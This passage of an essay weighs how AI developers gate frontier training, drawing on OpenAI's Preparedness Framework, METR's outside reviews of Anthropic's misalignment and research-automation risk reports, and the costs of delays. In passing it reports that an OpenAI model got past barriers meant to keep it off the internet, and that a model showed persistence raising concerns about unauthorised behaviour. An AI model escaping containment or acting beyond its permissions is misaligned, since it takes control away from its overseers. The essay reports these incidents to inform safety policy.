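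OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes accept a delay. Beaumont (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

But OpenAI sets that standard itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, internal advisers recommend safeguards, the company's leadership can reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard (Fortune, 2026). A company that writes the standard after halting can make it as easy to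 meet as it likes. The framework is also voluntary, although EU law has required frontier developers to have some policy of this kind since August 2025.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter gate, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

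### Can outsiders check the evidence?

METR has come closest to acting as an outside judge. None of its reviews of Anthropic concerned a research deadline, but they show what such a judge could do.

METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields.

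In October, three METR researchers reached a similar verdict about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

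They also had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. In two further reviews in November, METR saw much more private information. Anthropic could still redact that information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is an improvement because readers at least know where the gaps are.

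The reviews also show a problem with gates. METR twice agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. A gate that required adequate evidence would have held back models that METR considered low-risk. A gate that required only a correct conclusion would have let them through, but partly because they were not yet capable of doing much harm, and that reason gets weaker with every new model. The stricter gate seems better for alignment research, even though it will sometimes cause delays that prove unnecessary, because a deadline is worth little if the developer can meet it without showing that its method works.

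Cotra, who works at METR, warns against expecting too much from outside verification at this stage. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have evaluators produce and publish more evidence than certify companies' claims, so that other scientists could also judge the evaluators and notice if a company had picked a friendly one. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard this will be, but her argument is persuasive. If a developer announced in 2029 that it had met an alignment deadline, a certificate from one evaluator would be a poor substitute for evidence that other researchers could examine.

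### What would these remedies cost?

Gates delay releases and sometimes the research itself. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. Some of these stops were responses to incidents rather than planned reviews, but a working gate would impose similar delays.

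A delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if the alternative is releasing a model that nobody can control. A delay of several years is harder to accept, because a company that waits that long while its competitors continue may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over the rest of the industry. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that a company can show how to build AI responsibly far more effectively if it is at the frontier. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to stay there, but it isn't obviously wrong. A company would find it much easier to keep its gates shut if every leading developer had the same ones.

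Penalties for missed dates have a different drawback. On the weapon curve, a team that wanted a 90 percent chance of meeting its date would have to announce a four-year plan as a nine-year one. It might then work more slowly, or lose its funding to a team that promised four years. The safest choice would be to publish no date, which developers can already do easily. Anthropic currently has no dated goal for alignment.

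Governments and funders would do better to penalise a laboratory for dropping a goal without saying so than for missing a date. A laboratory that begins in January 2027 could say that it is aiming for January 2031, with a 25 percent chance of success by then and a 60 percent chance of ever succeeding. If it missed the date, nobody could fairly call that a broken promise. Across a dozen such goals, readers could check whether about a quarter of those given a 25 percent chance were met on time. Governments and funders could accept missed targets from a laboratory that keeps a record of such forecasts and their outcomes.
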